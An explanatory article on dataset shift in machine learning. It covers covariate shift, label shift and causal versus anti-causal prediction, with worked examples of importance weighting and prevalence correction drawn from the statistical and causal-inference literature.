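# Covariate shift and anti-causal learning: why predictors trained on spurious correlations fail

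## What does it mean for the data to change, and what do causes have to do with it?

Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data a predictor learned from and the data people later use it on. Almost every predictor is subject to some of it. For example, a bank fits a credit model to last decade's borrowers and applies it to this year's, or a hospital buys a diagnostic model built on another hospital's patients. Some predictors still work on the new data and others fail badly, and researchers have tried to explain the difference in two ways. Statisticians describe which parts of a probability distribution have changed. Researchers in causal inference describe the process that produced the data and ask which parts of that process a change can affect.

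### Learning from a sample

In a prediction problem, the features X are the predictor's inputs, such as the words of an email or a patient's age and blood pressure. The label Y is what someone wants to know, such as whether the email is spam or the patient has the disease. A joint probability distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of features and label occurs. A predictor is a function f that maps features to a predicted label, and a loss function scores the prediction. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of f, written R(f), is its average loss over the distribution, which for this simple loss is the error rate.

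Modellers cannot compute the risk because they don't know P(X, Y). They can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training data, a sample of m labelled examples. Ordinary training amounts to empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the function with the lowest empirical risk from some class of candidates.

Why should a function that did well on the sample do well on new cases? Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, set out the standard answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function f in the class satisfies

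R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + √( [ h (ln(2m/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ) ] / m )

Here R_emp(f) is the empirical risk and h is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that functions in the class can split into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for some sets of three points but for no set of four, so h = 3. With this h and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.16 for 1,000 examples and about 0.06 for 10,000.

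The argument requires the examples to be independent draws from one distribution, the training distribution, and R(f) is the average loss under that distribution. The cases the predictor is used on come from the deployment distribution. If the two differ, the bound still limits the error on new cases from the training distribution, but it doesn't limit the error at deployment. This remains true even with ten million examples, which would bring the square root down to about 0.002. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) gives the example of a vision system that normally recognises cows with high accuracy but may miss a cow on a beach if cows and beaches seldom appeared together in the training photographs.

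### Two ways to write one distribution

To describe a change, one first has to break the joint distribution into parts. Probability theory allows two ways of doing it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

P(X) describes how common each kind of input is. P(Y | X) is the probability of each label given the input, which a predictor is trained to estimate. P(Y) is the base rate of each label, and P(X | Y) describes how common each kind of input is among examples with a given label.

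Some invented numbers help. Take 1,000 emails, and let the only feature be whether the message contains the word "prize".

| | contains "prize" | does not | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| spam | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| genuine | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The proportion of emails that are spam and also contain the word is 0.12. We can calculate this as P(X) P(Y | X) = 0.16 × 0.75 or as P(Y) P(X | Y) = 0.20 × 0.60. The choice matters only when one of the four numbers changes, because we then have to determine which of the others stayed the same.

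In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey describes the ways data can change. The most basic is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statistician's word for a feature.) Storkey's example is a model that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer within five years from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk of a person who still smokes twenty cigarettes a day, so the relation the model learned still holds.

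In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Storkey calls this prior probability shift. Suppose that spam rises to half of all mail, while spam and genuine mail each read as they did before. Out of 1,000 emails, 300 of the 500 spam messages and 25 of the 500 genuine ones now contain the word "prize". An email containing the word is therefore spam with probability 300/325, or 0.92. The filter learned the old probability of 0.75, which is now too low.

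Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X) itself. Suppose a model estimates house prices from floor area, age and street. If a railway station then opens nearby, the same house on the same street sells for more. The definition overlaps with label shift, which also changed P(Y | X) in the spam example, so the term is useful mainly when new base rates cannot explain the change. In those cases, the reason is often a cause that nobody recorded among the features, such as the station.

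Concept shift is not on Storkey's own list. The list has six entries, and the four beyond covariate and prior probability shift are mostly accounts of how a mismatch comes about:

- Sample selection bias arises when a case's chance of entering the training data depends on its label. If the chance depends on the features alone, the problem reduces to covariate shift.
- Imbalanced data is the modeller's own doing. To study a rare class, the modeller discards cases of the common one, which produces a label shift of known size.
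- Domain shift is a change in measurement, such as new lighting or a currency that has lost value. The underlying quantity bears on the label as before, but the recorded number does not.
- Source component shift occurs when data come from several sources, say several factories making one product, and the proportions change.

Storkey attached a causal diagram to each entry in the list, and these diagrams are more important than the list itself. A model of P(Y | X) can be excellent as long as nothing changes, whatever the causes behind the data. But Storkey warned that if the features do not cause the label, a change elsewhere in the system will in general alter P(Y | X) too, and good performance before the change is no evidence of good performance after it.

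### Causal graphs and structural causal models

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from A to B wherever A directly causes B. A is then called a parent of B. Most of the theory assumes that the arrows never form a loop.

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, in the form

X_i := f_i(parents of X_i, U_i)

U_i is a noise term that stands for everything affecting X_i that the model leaves out. We usually assume that the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out an unrecorded common cause of two variables in the graph. The sign := marks an assignment, as in a computer program. The right-hand side determines the left-hand side, so we cannot rearrange the equation as we could in algebra.

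The arrows get their meaning from intervention, which is setting a variable from outside. X has a causal effect on Y if, for at least two values of X, setting X to one gives a different distribution of Y than setting it to the other. In the model, an intervention replaces the variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, it deletes every arrow into that variable.

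A two-variable model that Schölkopf and von Kügelgen use shows how far this differs from observation:

X := U, Y := 3X + V

where U and V are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Set X to 1, and Y is normal with mean 3 and variance 1. Set Y to 3, and nothing happens to X, whose equation does not contain Y; its mean is still 0. Now leave the system alone and pick out the cases in which Y happened to come out at 3. Among those, the mean of X is 0.9. Y is thus a good guide to X, although nobody could move X by moving Y. Prediction in a fixed setting needs only this kind of association, which is why a modeller can go a long way without asking about causes.

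Two causal patterns among three variables matter later. One is the common cause, X ← Z → Y. Across European countries, the number of storks correlates with the human birth rate, and Schölkopf suggests economic development as a possible cause of both. If so, the association disappears among countries at the same level of development. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1956 that every statistical dependence between two variables has a causal origin: X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both. We cannot tell these cases apart from data on X and Y alone without further assumptions. For example, two genes may correlate equally well with a trait, but knocking out one weakens the trait while knocking out the other has no effect. The second gene correlates with the trait only because a third factor affects both.

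The other pattern is the common effect, X → Z ← Y. A flat battery and an empty fuel tank are unrelated among cars in general but strongly related among cars that will not start, because finding that the tank is full makes a flat battery more likely. Looking only at cases where a common effect has a particular value creates an association between its causes. Sample selection bias has this structure, with "entered the dataset" as the common effect of the features and the label.

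### Predicting effects and predicting causes

A predictor infers a label from features. Causation may run in the same direction, from features to label, or in the opposite direction. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) named these two cases causal and anticausal learning in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*.

In causal prediction, the features are the cause and the label is the effect. One example is predicting from a genomic sequence how a cell will splice a gene's transcript, which means cutting some stretches out and joining the rest before using it. This is causal prediction because the sequence influences where the cuts fall.

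In anti-causal prediction, the label is the cause and the features are its effects. For example, when someone writes a 7, their intention to write that digit causes the image on the paper, so a program that reads the digit from the image infers a cause from its effect. A doctor who diagnoses a disease from its symptoms does the same. Schölkopf and colleagues remark that anti-causal prediction may seem unnatural but is very common in machine learning.

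The subject matter does not always determine the causal direction. If a writer copies out digits from a list, the label causes the image. If the writer chooses a digit, draws it and then records which one it was, the writer's intention causes both the image and the recorded label. If an annotator labels old scans by looking at them, the image causes the recorded label. All three procedures could produce the same images with the same labels in the same proportions, but they would differ in what happens when someone changes the images or the labels.

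In Storkey's diagrams, covariate shift and label shift (there called prior probability shift) both change the distribution of the cause and leave the process that turns it into its effect unchanged. The cause is X in covariate shift and Y in label shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, therefore advises assuming covariate shift where you believe the features cause the label, and label shift where you believe the reverse. This is only a rule of thumb. The textbook's own example of covariate shift is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons, where the animal arguably causes the picture. P(Y | X) may hold steady in such a case simply because a clear picture of a cat leaves no doubt about the label.

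### Why should the mechanism stay put?

Probability theory does not require the process linking cause and effect to stay the same when the cause becomes more common. The causal account adds this as an assumption, called the independence of mechanisms, where a "mechanism" is the conditional distribution of an effect given its causes. For one cause C and one effect E, Schölkopf and colleagues assume that P(E | C) contains no information about P(C), and vice versa, and that if one of them changes, there is no reason to believe that the other changes at the same time. Schölkopf later distinguished two parts of this assumption, that changing one mechanism does not change another and that knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. The idea predates machine learning. In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo assumed that one could change a single equation of an economic model and leave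 the rest as they were.

This is different from statistical independence of the variables. Altitude and average temperature, for example, are strongly dependent, since high places are cold. Suppose weather stations in Austria and Switzerland sit at different heights, so P(altitude) differs between the two countries. The physics that makes air colder higher up is the same in both, so P(temperature | altitude) should be similar. P(altitude | temperature) is less stable, because the probability that a cold station is a high one depends on how many high stations people have built in that country.

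The example also shows why the assumption is plausible for natural processes. The people who chose the sites did not determine the physics of the atmosphere, and their choice does not change it. When the input and the mechanism arise separately like this, they would match or change together only by coincidence.

The assumption that a cause and its mechanism are independent is doubtful where the two share a history. Doctors choose a dose with the patient's likely response in mind, so the doses in a hospital's records carry information about how the drug works. If the response changes, for instance because bacteria become resistant, the prescribing changes too. Spammers likewise rewrite their messages to get past the filter. Schölkopf's example of an extreme violation is a virtual-reality headset, which tracks the wearer's head and redraws the scene to match, so what reaches the eye depends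 by design on where the viewer stands. Evolution can also create dependence. Genomes and splicing machinery evolved together, so it would be surprising if they were entirely independent, although Schölkopf and colleagues treat splicing as a favourable case because they take the basic machinery to be stable across species whose genomes differ.

A second limit is that independence allows the mechanism to stay the same when the cause changes, but does not guarantee that it will. For example, a smoking ban might come into force in the same year that manufacturers change what they put in cigarettes. Even if the two events were unrelated, a risk model trained on the old data would be wrong. To address this, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen add a stronger hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms at once. That is a claim about how the world tends to behave, and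 someone has to judge whether it holds in each application.

For more than two variables, a causal graph without hidden common causes splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

One of these variables is the label and the others are possible features. We can then describe what may change by listing factors in the product. For example, the ages of the patients may differ between two hospitals while the way the disease produces its symptoms stays the same. But the predictor learned the distribution of the label given the features the modeller supplied, and this distribution may not be one of these factors. The theory is meant to determine which learned conditional distributions stay the same, given a causal graph and a list of what may change.

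## If only the inputs change, why would a predictor fail at all?

Under covariate shift, a predictor's error often rises even though P(Y | X), the relation it is supposed to learn, stays the same. There are two reasons for this. The model class may be too simple to contain the true relation, so every model in it is wrong for some inputs, and ordinary training picks one whose errors are mostly where training examples are rare. Or the class may be rich enough, but the training data contain too few examples of the inputs that are common at deployment.

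### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose Y is exactly x², and x takes only the values 0, 1 and 2. A modeller who doesn't know this fits a straight line by least squares. Small values of x are common in the training data and large ones at deployment.

| x | true Y | training frequency | deployment frequency | line fitted to training data | best line for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
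| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.21 | −0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 3.05 | 3.79 |

The line fitted to the training data has a mean squared error of about 0.19 in training and 0.49 at deployment, even though the relation between x and Y has not changed. The line underpredicts by 0.95 at x = 2, which accounts for a tenth of the cases in training and nearly half of them at deployment. The best line for deployment has an error of 0.19 there but would have had an error of 0.49 in training, so ERM did not select it.

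A quadratic model removes this problem because it can pass through all three points, but the shortage of data at x = 2 remains. Suppose each label has random noise with variance 1, and about 100 of 1,000 training examples are at x = 2. The quadratic has three parameters for three values of x, so fitting it amounts to averaging the labels at each value separately. The noise in those averages adds about 0.003 to the squared error in training and 0.0057 at deployment, because many deployment inputs are at x = 2, where the average is based on only about 100 examples. Both increases are tiny. With only 20 training examples, there is a 12% chance that none is at x = 2, in which case the data do not determine the curve's height there.

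### Weighting the training examples

If the modeller knows which inputs will be common at deployment, there is a standard remedy for the straight line's problem. Write P′(x) for the deployment frequency of an input and R′(f) for the average loss of a predictor f at deployment. Then

R′(f) = Σₓ P′(x) Σ_y P(y | x) · loss(f(x), y)

= Σₓ P(x) · [P′(x) / P(x)] · Σ_y P(y | x) · loss(f(x), y)

The second line multiplies and divides by P(x), which rewrites the deployment risk as an average over the training distribution, with each example's loss multiplied by the importance weight w(x) = P′(x)/P(x). The derivation assumes that P(y | x) is the same in both settings, since otherwise the deployment risk would contain a different conditional distribution. It also assumes that P(x) is above zero wherever P′(x) is, since otherwise the ratio is undefined.

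Importance weighting means minimising this weighted loss over the training sample. In the example, the weights are 0.22, 1 and 4.5. Least squares on the training data with these weights gives the line in the last column of the table, and the deployment error falls back to about 0.19. The remaining error comes from restricting the predictor to a straight line.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when to weight training examples by the ratio P′(x)/P(x). If the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true P(Y | X), this ratio is the best weight as the sample size goes to infinity. If the model is correctly specified, the best weight in the same limit is 1 for every example, which is ordinary training. For moderate sample sizes, the best weight lies somewhere between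 the two.

### Estimating the weights

The modeller doesn't know P(x) or P′(x), so the weights must be estimated. This requires a sample of deployment inputs but no deployment labels, which makes the method attractive where labels are expensive. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) advise against estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other, because density estimation is hard when there are many features. They and others estimate the ratio directly.

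One way to estimate w(x) is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If the two are mixed in equal numbers and c(x) is the probability that an input with value x came from deployment, then w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)). At x = 2 in the example, c(x) is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, which gives the correct weight of 4.5.

Kernel mean matching instead chooses weights to make the weighted averages of many functions of the input over the training data equal the plain averages of those functions over the deployment data. In the example, the functions x and x² are enough. Requiring their averages to match and the weights to average 1 gives three equations, whose only solution is 0.22, 1 and 4.5. Sugiyama and colleagues' own method builds w(x) as a sum of bumps centred on deployment inputs and adjusts the bumps' heights to make the observed deployment inputs as probable as possible.

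Even the direct methods have trouble with images or long records. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) first learns a short summary of the features and then computes the weights from that summary. If the summary keeps everything relevant to the label, the difficulty of estimating the ratio depends on the length of the summary rather than the number of original features. The method had the highest average deployment accuracy of four variants compared on six synthetic and real datasets.

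### What weighting costs

The weighted loss is right on average, but an average that leans on a few heavily weighted examples is a noisy one. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, measured the cost for known weights. For one fixed predictor, a loss between 0 and 1, m training examples and weights no larger than M, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R′(f) ≤ weighted training loss + 2M ln(1/δ) / (3m) + √( 2 E[w²] ln(1/δ) / m )

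where E[w²] is the average squared weight over the training distribution. It equals 1 when there is no shift and is larger otherwise. In the last term it divides the sample size, so m weighted examples are worth roughly m/E[w²] ordinary ones. For the weights 0.22, 1 and 4.5, E[w²] is about 2.5, and the effective sample size is about 40% of the real one.

That drawback is tolerable, but it can be far worse. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 in both settings, with standard deviation 1 in training and 10 at deployment. A few training inputs can then get very large weights, even though, as Cortes and colleagues remark, one might expect this to be an easy case because the training inputs lie in the middle of the deployment inputs. A training input at the centre has weight 0.1, and one at a distance of 4 has weight 275. A sample of 10,000 will contain perhaps one point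 that far out, and it counts for as much as 2,750 points at the centre. About two thirds of the deployment inputs lie even farther out. For normal distributions, E[w²] is finite only if the training standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the deployment one, so it is infinite here.

Cortes and colleagues also simulated a classification task with ratios on either side of that limit. With a ratio of 0.75, importance weighting learned the task fairly quickly. With a ratio of 0.3, its error after 5,000 training examples was still close to 50%, no better than random guessing.

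Practitioners often cap the largest weights. In the same task, at the favourable ratio, capping the top 1% made the results worse, because those weights were correct and the examples carrying them mattered. Sorting the examples by weight, dividing them into groups and giving each example its group's average weight worked better than using the exact weights.

Another compromise raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 gives ordinary training and 1 gives full importance weighting. In the x² example, a power of one half gives a deployment error of 0.25, compared with 0.49 without weights and 0.19 with full weights, and keeps the effective sample size at 76%. Researchers are still studying how to choose the power. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that the usual practice of picking one value ignores the uncertainty about how much correction the data can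 support, and instead combines models fitted with different amounts of weighting.

### When the model can hold the truth

A more flexible model can help, because a correctly specified model has the same best parameters whatever the input distribution. Tian (2024) proves this in *Lecture 3*. At any single value of x, the true parameters give the observed labels the highest expected log-likelihood, so they are also best on average over x, whichever P(X) we average with. In the example, the curve we estimate by fitting a quadratic to the training data is therefore also the right one for deployment.

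Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, strengthened this result considerably. Shimodaira had shown that unweighted maximum likelihood is best among weighted versions of itself, and only in the limit of infinite data. Ge and colleagues proved that, for a broad range of correctly specified parametric models and a finite but large enough sample of n examples, it is minimax optimal among all methods. In other words, no method can guarantee a smaller excess error in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. The excess error is the deployment error above that of the true model, and it behaves like

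Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training and deployment inputs. The inverse of I_S describes how uncertain the training data leave each parameter, and I_T describes how much an error in each parameter matters at deployment. The trace of I_S⁻¹I_T (the sum of its diagonal entries) is large when deployment depends heavily on parameters that the training data leave uncertain.

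Suppose the true relation in the example were a straight line plus noise of variance 1, with the same frequencies as before. Importance weights would then be unnecessary, and using them would raise the fitted line's excess squared error from about 3.1/n to about 4.7/n, so the weighted fit would need about 50% more examples to do equally well. If the inputs had not shifted, the excess error would be 2/n. Covariate shift therefore makes even a correct model worse, but the added error shrinks toward zero with more data.

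The formula also applies when importance weighting has no guarantee. In a linear regression with ten features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in training, the weights can have no upper limit if the average deployment input moves five standard deviations away. But the trace rises only from 10 to 35, so the unweighted fit needs 3.5 times as much data to be as accurate as it would be without the shift.

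Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be close to correctly specified. Sugiyama and colleagues had already answered a version of this argument in 2008. A very flexible model has a large variance, so the modeller must choose one that is only as flexible as it needs to be, usually by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the training data and testing on the rest. Under covariate shift, that test misestimates deployment error. It would score the straight line in the example at 0.19, when its deployment error is 0.49. So even someone who fits without weights may need them to choose the model. Ge and colleagues also note that unweighted training is provably not optimal in some nonparametric settings, where the model has no fixed number of parameters, and they prove that it can converge to the wrong answer when the model is misspecified. Their theorem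 about correctly specified models is a strong reason not to weight automatically, but it doesn't rule out weighting for simple models.

### Weights in neural networks

Neural networks can usually fit every training example, which leaves no errors for importance weights to trade off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the weights still affect what a network learns. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, counting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights they tried no longer had this effect. Networks trained with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test images, on average. Networks that shared a weighting and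 differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%, so changing the weights made no more difference than changing the starting point. They found the same pattern when 5% of the training labels were wrong, and when they trained a language model (BERT) to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing.

These were class weights, which belong to the correction of label shift, but the explanation covers weights of any kind. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, shrinks roughly like e^(−z), where z is the margin by which the network gets an example right. Multiplying the loss by w gives

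w · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

so a weight of 4.5 does the same as lowering the margin by 1.5. That matters when margins are around 1. Once the network has separated the classes, it can go on lowering its loss by scaling up its outputs, and when the margins have reached 100 a difference of 1.5 is negligible. For linear models on separable data, earlier theory had shown that training approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. The position of that boundary depends on where the training points lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the theory to nonlinear networks, and *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extended it to methods that adjust the weights during training.

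Later work has narrowed the conclusion. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traces the problem to the exponential tail of the loss. If the loss instead shrinks like 1/z as the margin z grows, a weight of 4.5 effectively divides the margin by 4.5, which still matters however large the margins become. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The effect also depends on training time. In their experiment, the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to lose their influence, but people usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also reports that weights can still affect generalisation when training stops after a finite number of steps. Weighting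 a short fine-tuning run therefore probably helps, though how much depends on when the run stops.

If a network fits all its training data however the examples are weighted, many different functions would fit equally well, and these can give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. A later section, on the features that networks favour, discusses which of these functions training produces.

### Inputs the training data never covered

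Importance weighting can't help where P(x) is zero, because there are no training examples to reweight. Suppose the deployment inputs in the x² example include x = 3. The function x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2) agrees with x² at 0, 1 and 2, but at 3 it gives 15 instead of 9. Either function could be the true relation under the covariate shift assumption, which only requires the relation to be the same in training and deployment. No training example shows what the relation is at 3. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls this lack of coverage typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning. A photograph has so many pixels that hardly any deployment image closely matches a training image in all of them.

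*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines what a learner can guarantee from labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. In one construction, the training inputs are the odd-numbered points along a line, all labelled 0, and the deployment inputs are the even-numbered points between them, all labelled 1. The learner mislabels every deployment input, even though P(Y | X) never changes and the two sets of inputs can be arbitrarily close together. Giving each set a tiny share of the other's points would technically make them overlap, but it wouldn't help a learner with a sample of realistic size.

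Another of their examples concerns weighting. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their label is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The model must predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, which gives an error of 10%. All deployment inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, so weighting moves the threshold up to 1. If the deployment labels are 1, as in the training data, weighting is right on every input and ordinary training is wrong on every one. If they are 0, the results are reversed. The learner receives the same labelled examples and the same unlabelled inputs in both cases.

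The case with label 0 breaks the covariate shift assumption. Ben-David and colleagues fix this by combining it with the odd and even points, so that the assumption holds in both versions and the learner still can't tell them apart. Any algorithm then has an error of at least 50% at least half the time on one of the two versions. An earlier result they cite does guarantee success when the two input distributions are similar as measured by the model class and a single model in the class does well in both settings. Once those two conditions hold, the covariate shift assumption adds nothing to the guarantee. These failures are worst cases, and real relations are usually smoother than alternating points, but smoothness is an additional assumption, and success then depends on it.

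### A stable relation is an assumption about causes

The discussion so far assumes that P(Y | X) stays the same across environments. In *Semi-Generative Modelling*, von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019) point out that this is implicitly a causal assumption. Suppose the change of environment directly affects a feature that the label also affects. Because the feature is a common effect, conditioning on it makes the environment and the label dependent, so P(Y | X) generally differs between environments.

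The features need not all be causes of the label, however. A doctor might predict a disease from symptoms and risk factors such as smoking. If two regions differ only in how many people smoke, the probability of disease given the risk factors and symptoms is the same in both, because it depends only on how smoking leads to the disease and how the disease produces its symptoms. The assumption fails when an environment interferes with the symptoms themselves or with how people record them.

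Importance weights cannot correct for a change in P(Y | X). A weight w(x) makes all the examples with input x count more or less, but it doesn't change the proportion of each label among them. Suppose one hospital sends only worrying cases to a specialist, and 60% of its patients with a specialist's note have the disease. A second hospital sends everyone, and 10% of its patients with a note have the disease. Weighting can change how much the first hospital's patients with a note count in training, but 60% of them will still be ill, so a predictor fitted to them will still treat the note as a sign of disease. More data from the first hospital will only make the estimate of 60% more precise. Similarly, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) prove in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning* that, for causal prediction, extra labelled training data reduce the excess error at deployment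 only if P(Y | X) is the same in both settings. Covariate shift can explain why a predictor does badly on patients unlike any it was trained on, but this predictor fails at the second hospital even if the patients there are just like the first's, because everyone there has a note and it no longer indicates disease.

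## What changes when the label causes the features?

When the label causes the features, P(Y | X) can change even if nobody interferes with the features or with how people record them. If a disease becomes rarer, a symptom can become a poor predictor of it, even though the disease still causes that symptom in the same share of patients. Similarly, the word "prize" became a stronger sign of spam when spam became more common.

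### One sign at two prevalences

Suppose a clinical sign appears in 90% of people who have a disease and in 10% of people who don't. Researchers train a predictor on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, as is usual in a case-control study. A clinic then uses the predictor on the general public, of whom 1% are ill.

| per 1,000 people | training study | clinic |
|---|---|---|
| ill, with the sign | 450 | 9 |
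| ill, without the sign | 50 | 1 |
| healthy, with the sign | 50 | 99 |
| healthy, without the sign | 450 | 891 |
| probability of disease given the sign | 450/500 = 0.90 | 9/108 = 0.083 |

The disease produces the sign equally often in both places. But of every 1,000 people at the clinic, the predictor gives 108 a 90% chance of being ill, and 99 of those 108 are healthy.

Bayes' rule shows where the change comes from:

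P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / P(X), where P(X) = Σ_y P(X | y) P(y)

P(X | Y) is the mechanism by which the disease produces the sign, and P(Y) is the prevalence. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that in causal prediction, P(Y | X) is itself the mechanism, so if mechanisms are independent, it has no reason to change when P(X) does. In anti-causal prediction, the predictor learns a combination of the mechanism and the prevalence, which changes when the prevalence does. They conclude that it is generally better to model P(X | Y) first and then apply Bayes' rule. This is easy for one yes-or-no sign but hard for a chest X-ray, where it would require a model of how every pixel depends on the disease. The later section on comparing environments covers training methods designed for anti-causal data.

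The base rate matters less when the features strongly indicate the label. If every ill person and no healthy person had the sign, anyone with the sign would be ill with probability 1 at any prevalence above zero.

### The backward relation can be harder to describe

Schölkopf and colleagues also give a numerical example, X = Y + N, in which Y and the noise N are independent and uniformly distributed. For instance, Y could be the weight of a parcel's contents, from 0 to 3 kg, and N the weight of the packaging, from 0 to 1 kg. X is then the weight on the scale.

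Predicting the scale reading from the contents is simple, since the average reading is Y + 0.5 for every Y. The average weight of the contents for a given reading x follows three different lines:

- x/2 for readings below 1 kg, where the contents can weigh anything from 0 to x
- x − 0.5 for readings between 1 and 3 kg
- x/2 + 1 for readings above 3 kg, where the contents cannot weigh more than 3 kg

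Now suppose the sender stops shipping contents heavier than 1 kg. The average reading for contents of weight Y is still Y + 0.5, but the average weight of the contents becomes x/2 for every reading x. Parcels that weigh 1.5 kg used to hold 1 kg on average and now hold 0.75 kg.

The bends appear only because the two ranges have different widths. In the new shipments, both ranges are 1 kg wide, so the backward relation is a straight line too. Anti-causal prediction therefore doesn't always involve a more complicated function, but the function generally depends on P(Y).

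### Correcting for a new base rate

If the mechanism has stayed the same, the error is easy to correct. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard formula for a known new base rate. Multiply each predicted probability by the ratio of the new base rate to the old one, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. For a patient with the sign,

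ill: 0.90 × 0.01/0.50 = 0.018

healthy: 0.10 × 0.99/0.50 = 0.198

and 0.018/(0.018 + 0.198) = 0.083, as in the table. Nobody has to retrain the predictor.

The clinic may not know the prevalence, but it can estimate it without a single new diagnosis. If a share π of its patients are ill, the sign should appear in 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) of them. The clinic observes the sign in 10.8%, so

0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.108, which gives π = 0.01

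The rate of positive predictions is therefore not an estimate of the prevalence. Here it is almost eleven times too high, but it can also be too low. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a model trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. One week in January, it flags 5% of patients. They suspect that the true share is higher, because a model trained when the disease was rare will underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

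The same calculation works for any number of labels and any fixed predictor. Write ŷ for the predicted label, p for training probabilities and q for deployment probabilities. Then

q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j p(ŷ = i | y = j) · q(y = j)

There is one equation for each label. The modeller measures the probabilities p(ŷ = i | y = j), known as the confusion matrix, on labelled data that the predictor did not train on. Counting the predictions at deployment gives the left-hand side, and solving the equations gives the new base rates. Saerens and colleagues already described this as the standard procedure in 2002, and Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a forerunner in 1966. Their own contribution was to prove that the estimate converges to the true base rates and to bound its error, under three conditions:

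- P(X | Y) is the same in training and at deployment.
- Every label that occurs at deployment also occurs in the training data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible, which means that different base rates lead to different rates of predictions. If a test were positive in 30% of ill people and 30% of healthy people, its positive rate would be 30% at every prevalence.

An inaccurate predictor can still work, but it needs more data. With 1,000 patients, the observed positive rate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Solving for π divides this by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the prevalence estimate has a standard error of 1.2 points, which is more than the 1% the clinic is trying to estimate. The estimate can be negative, in which case Lipton and colleagues set it to zero. If the sign appeared in 60% of ill people and 40% of healthy people, the divisor would be 0.2 and the standard error nearly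 8 points.

Saerens and colleagues proposed an iterative alternative, a case of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts with the training base rate, corrects every deployment patient's probability with the formula above, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate, and repeats. For the clinic, the estimates are 0.50, 0.19, 0.09, 0.06 and so on, approaching 0.01. The method uses each patient's probability rather than a yes-or-no prediction. But as *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) points out, it substitutes the predictor's outputs for the true probabilities, so the outputs need to be reasonably close to them.

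Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on three medical data sets. They trained small neural networks on 50 patients from each class and applied them to test sets in which one class made up 20%.

| | diabetes | breast cancer | liver disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| estimated share, EM (true share 20%) | 24.8% | 18.0% | 24.6% |
| estimated share, confusion matrix | 31.3% | 26.2% | 21.5% |
| accuracy without correction | 67.4% | 91.3% | 68.0% |
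| accuracy after EM | 76.3% | 92.0% | 75.7% |
| accuracy after confusion matrix | 74.4% | 92.1% | 75.5% |
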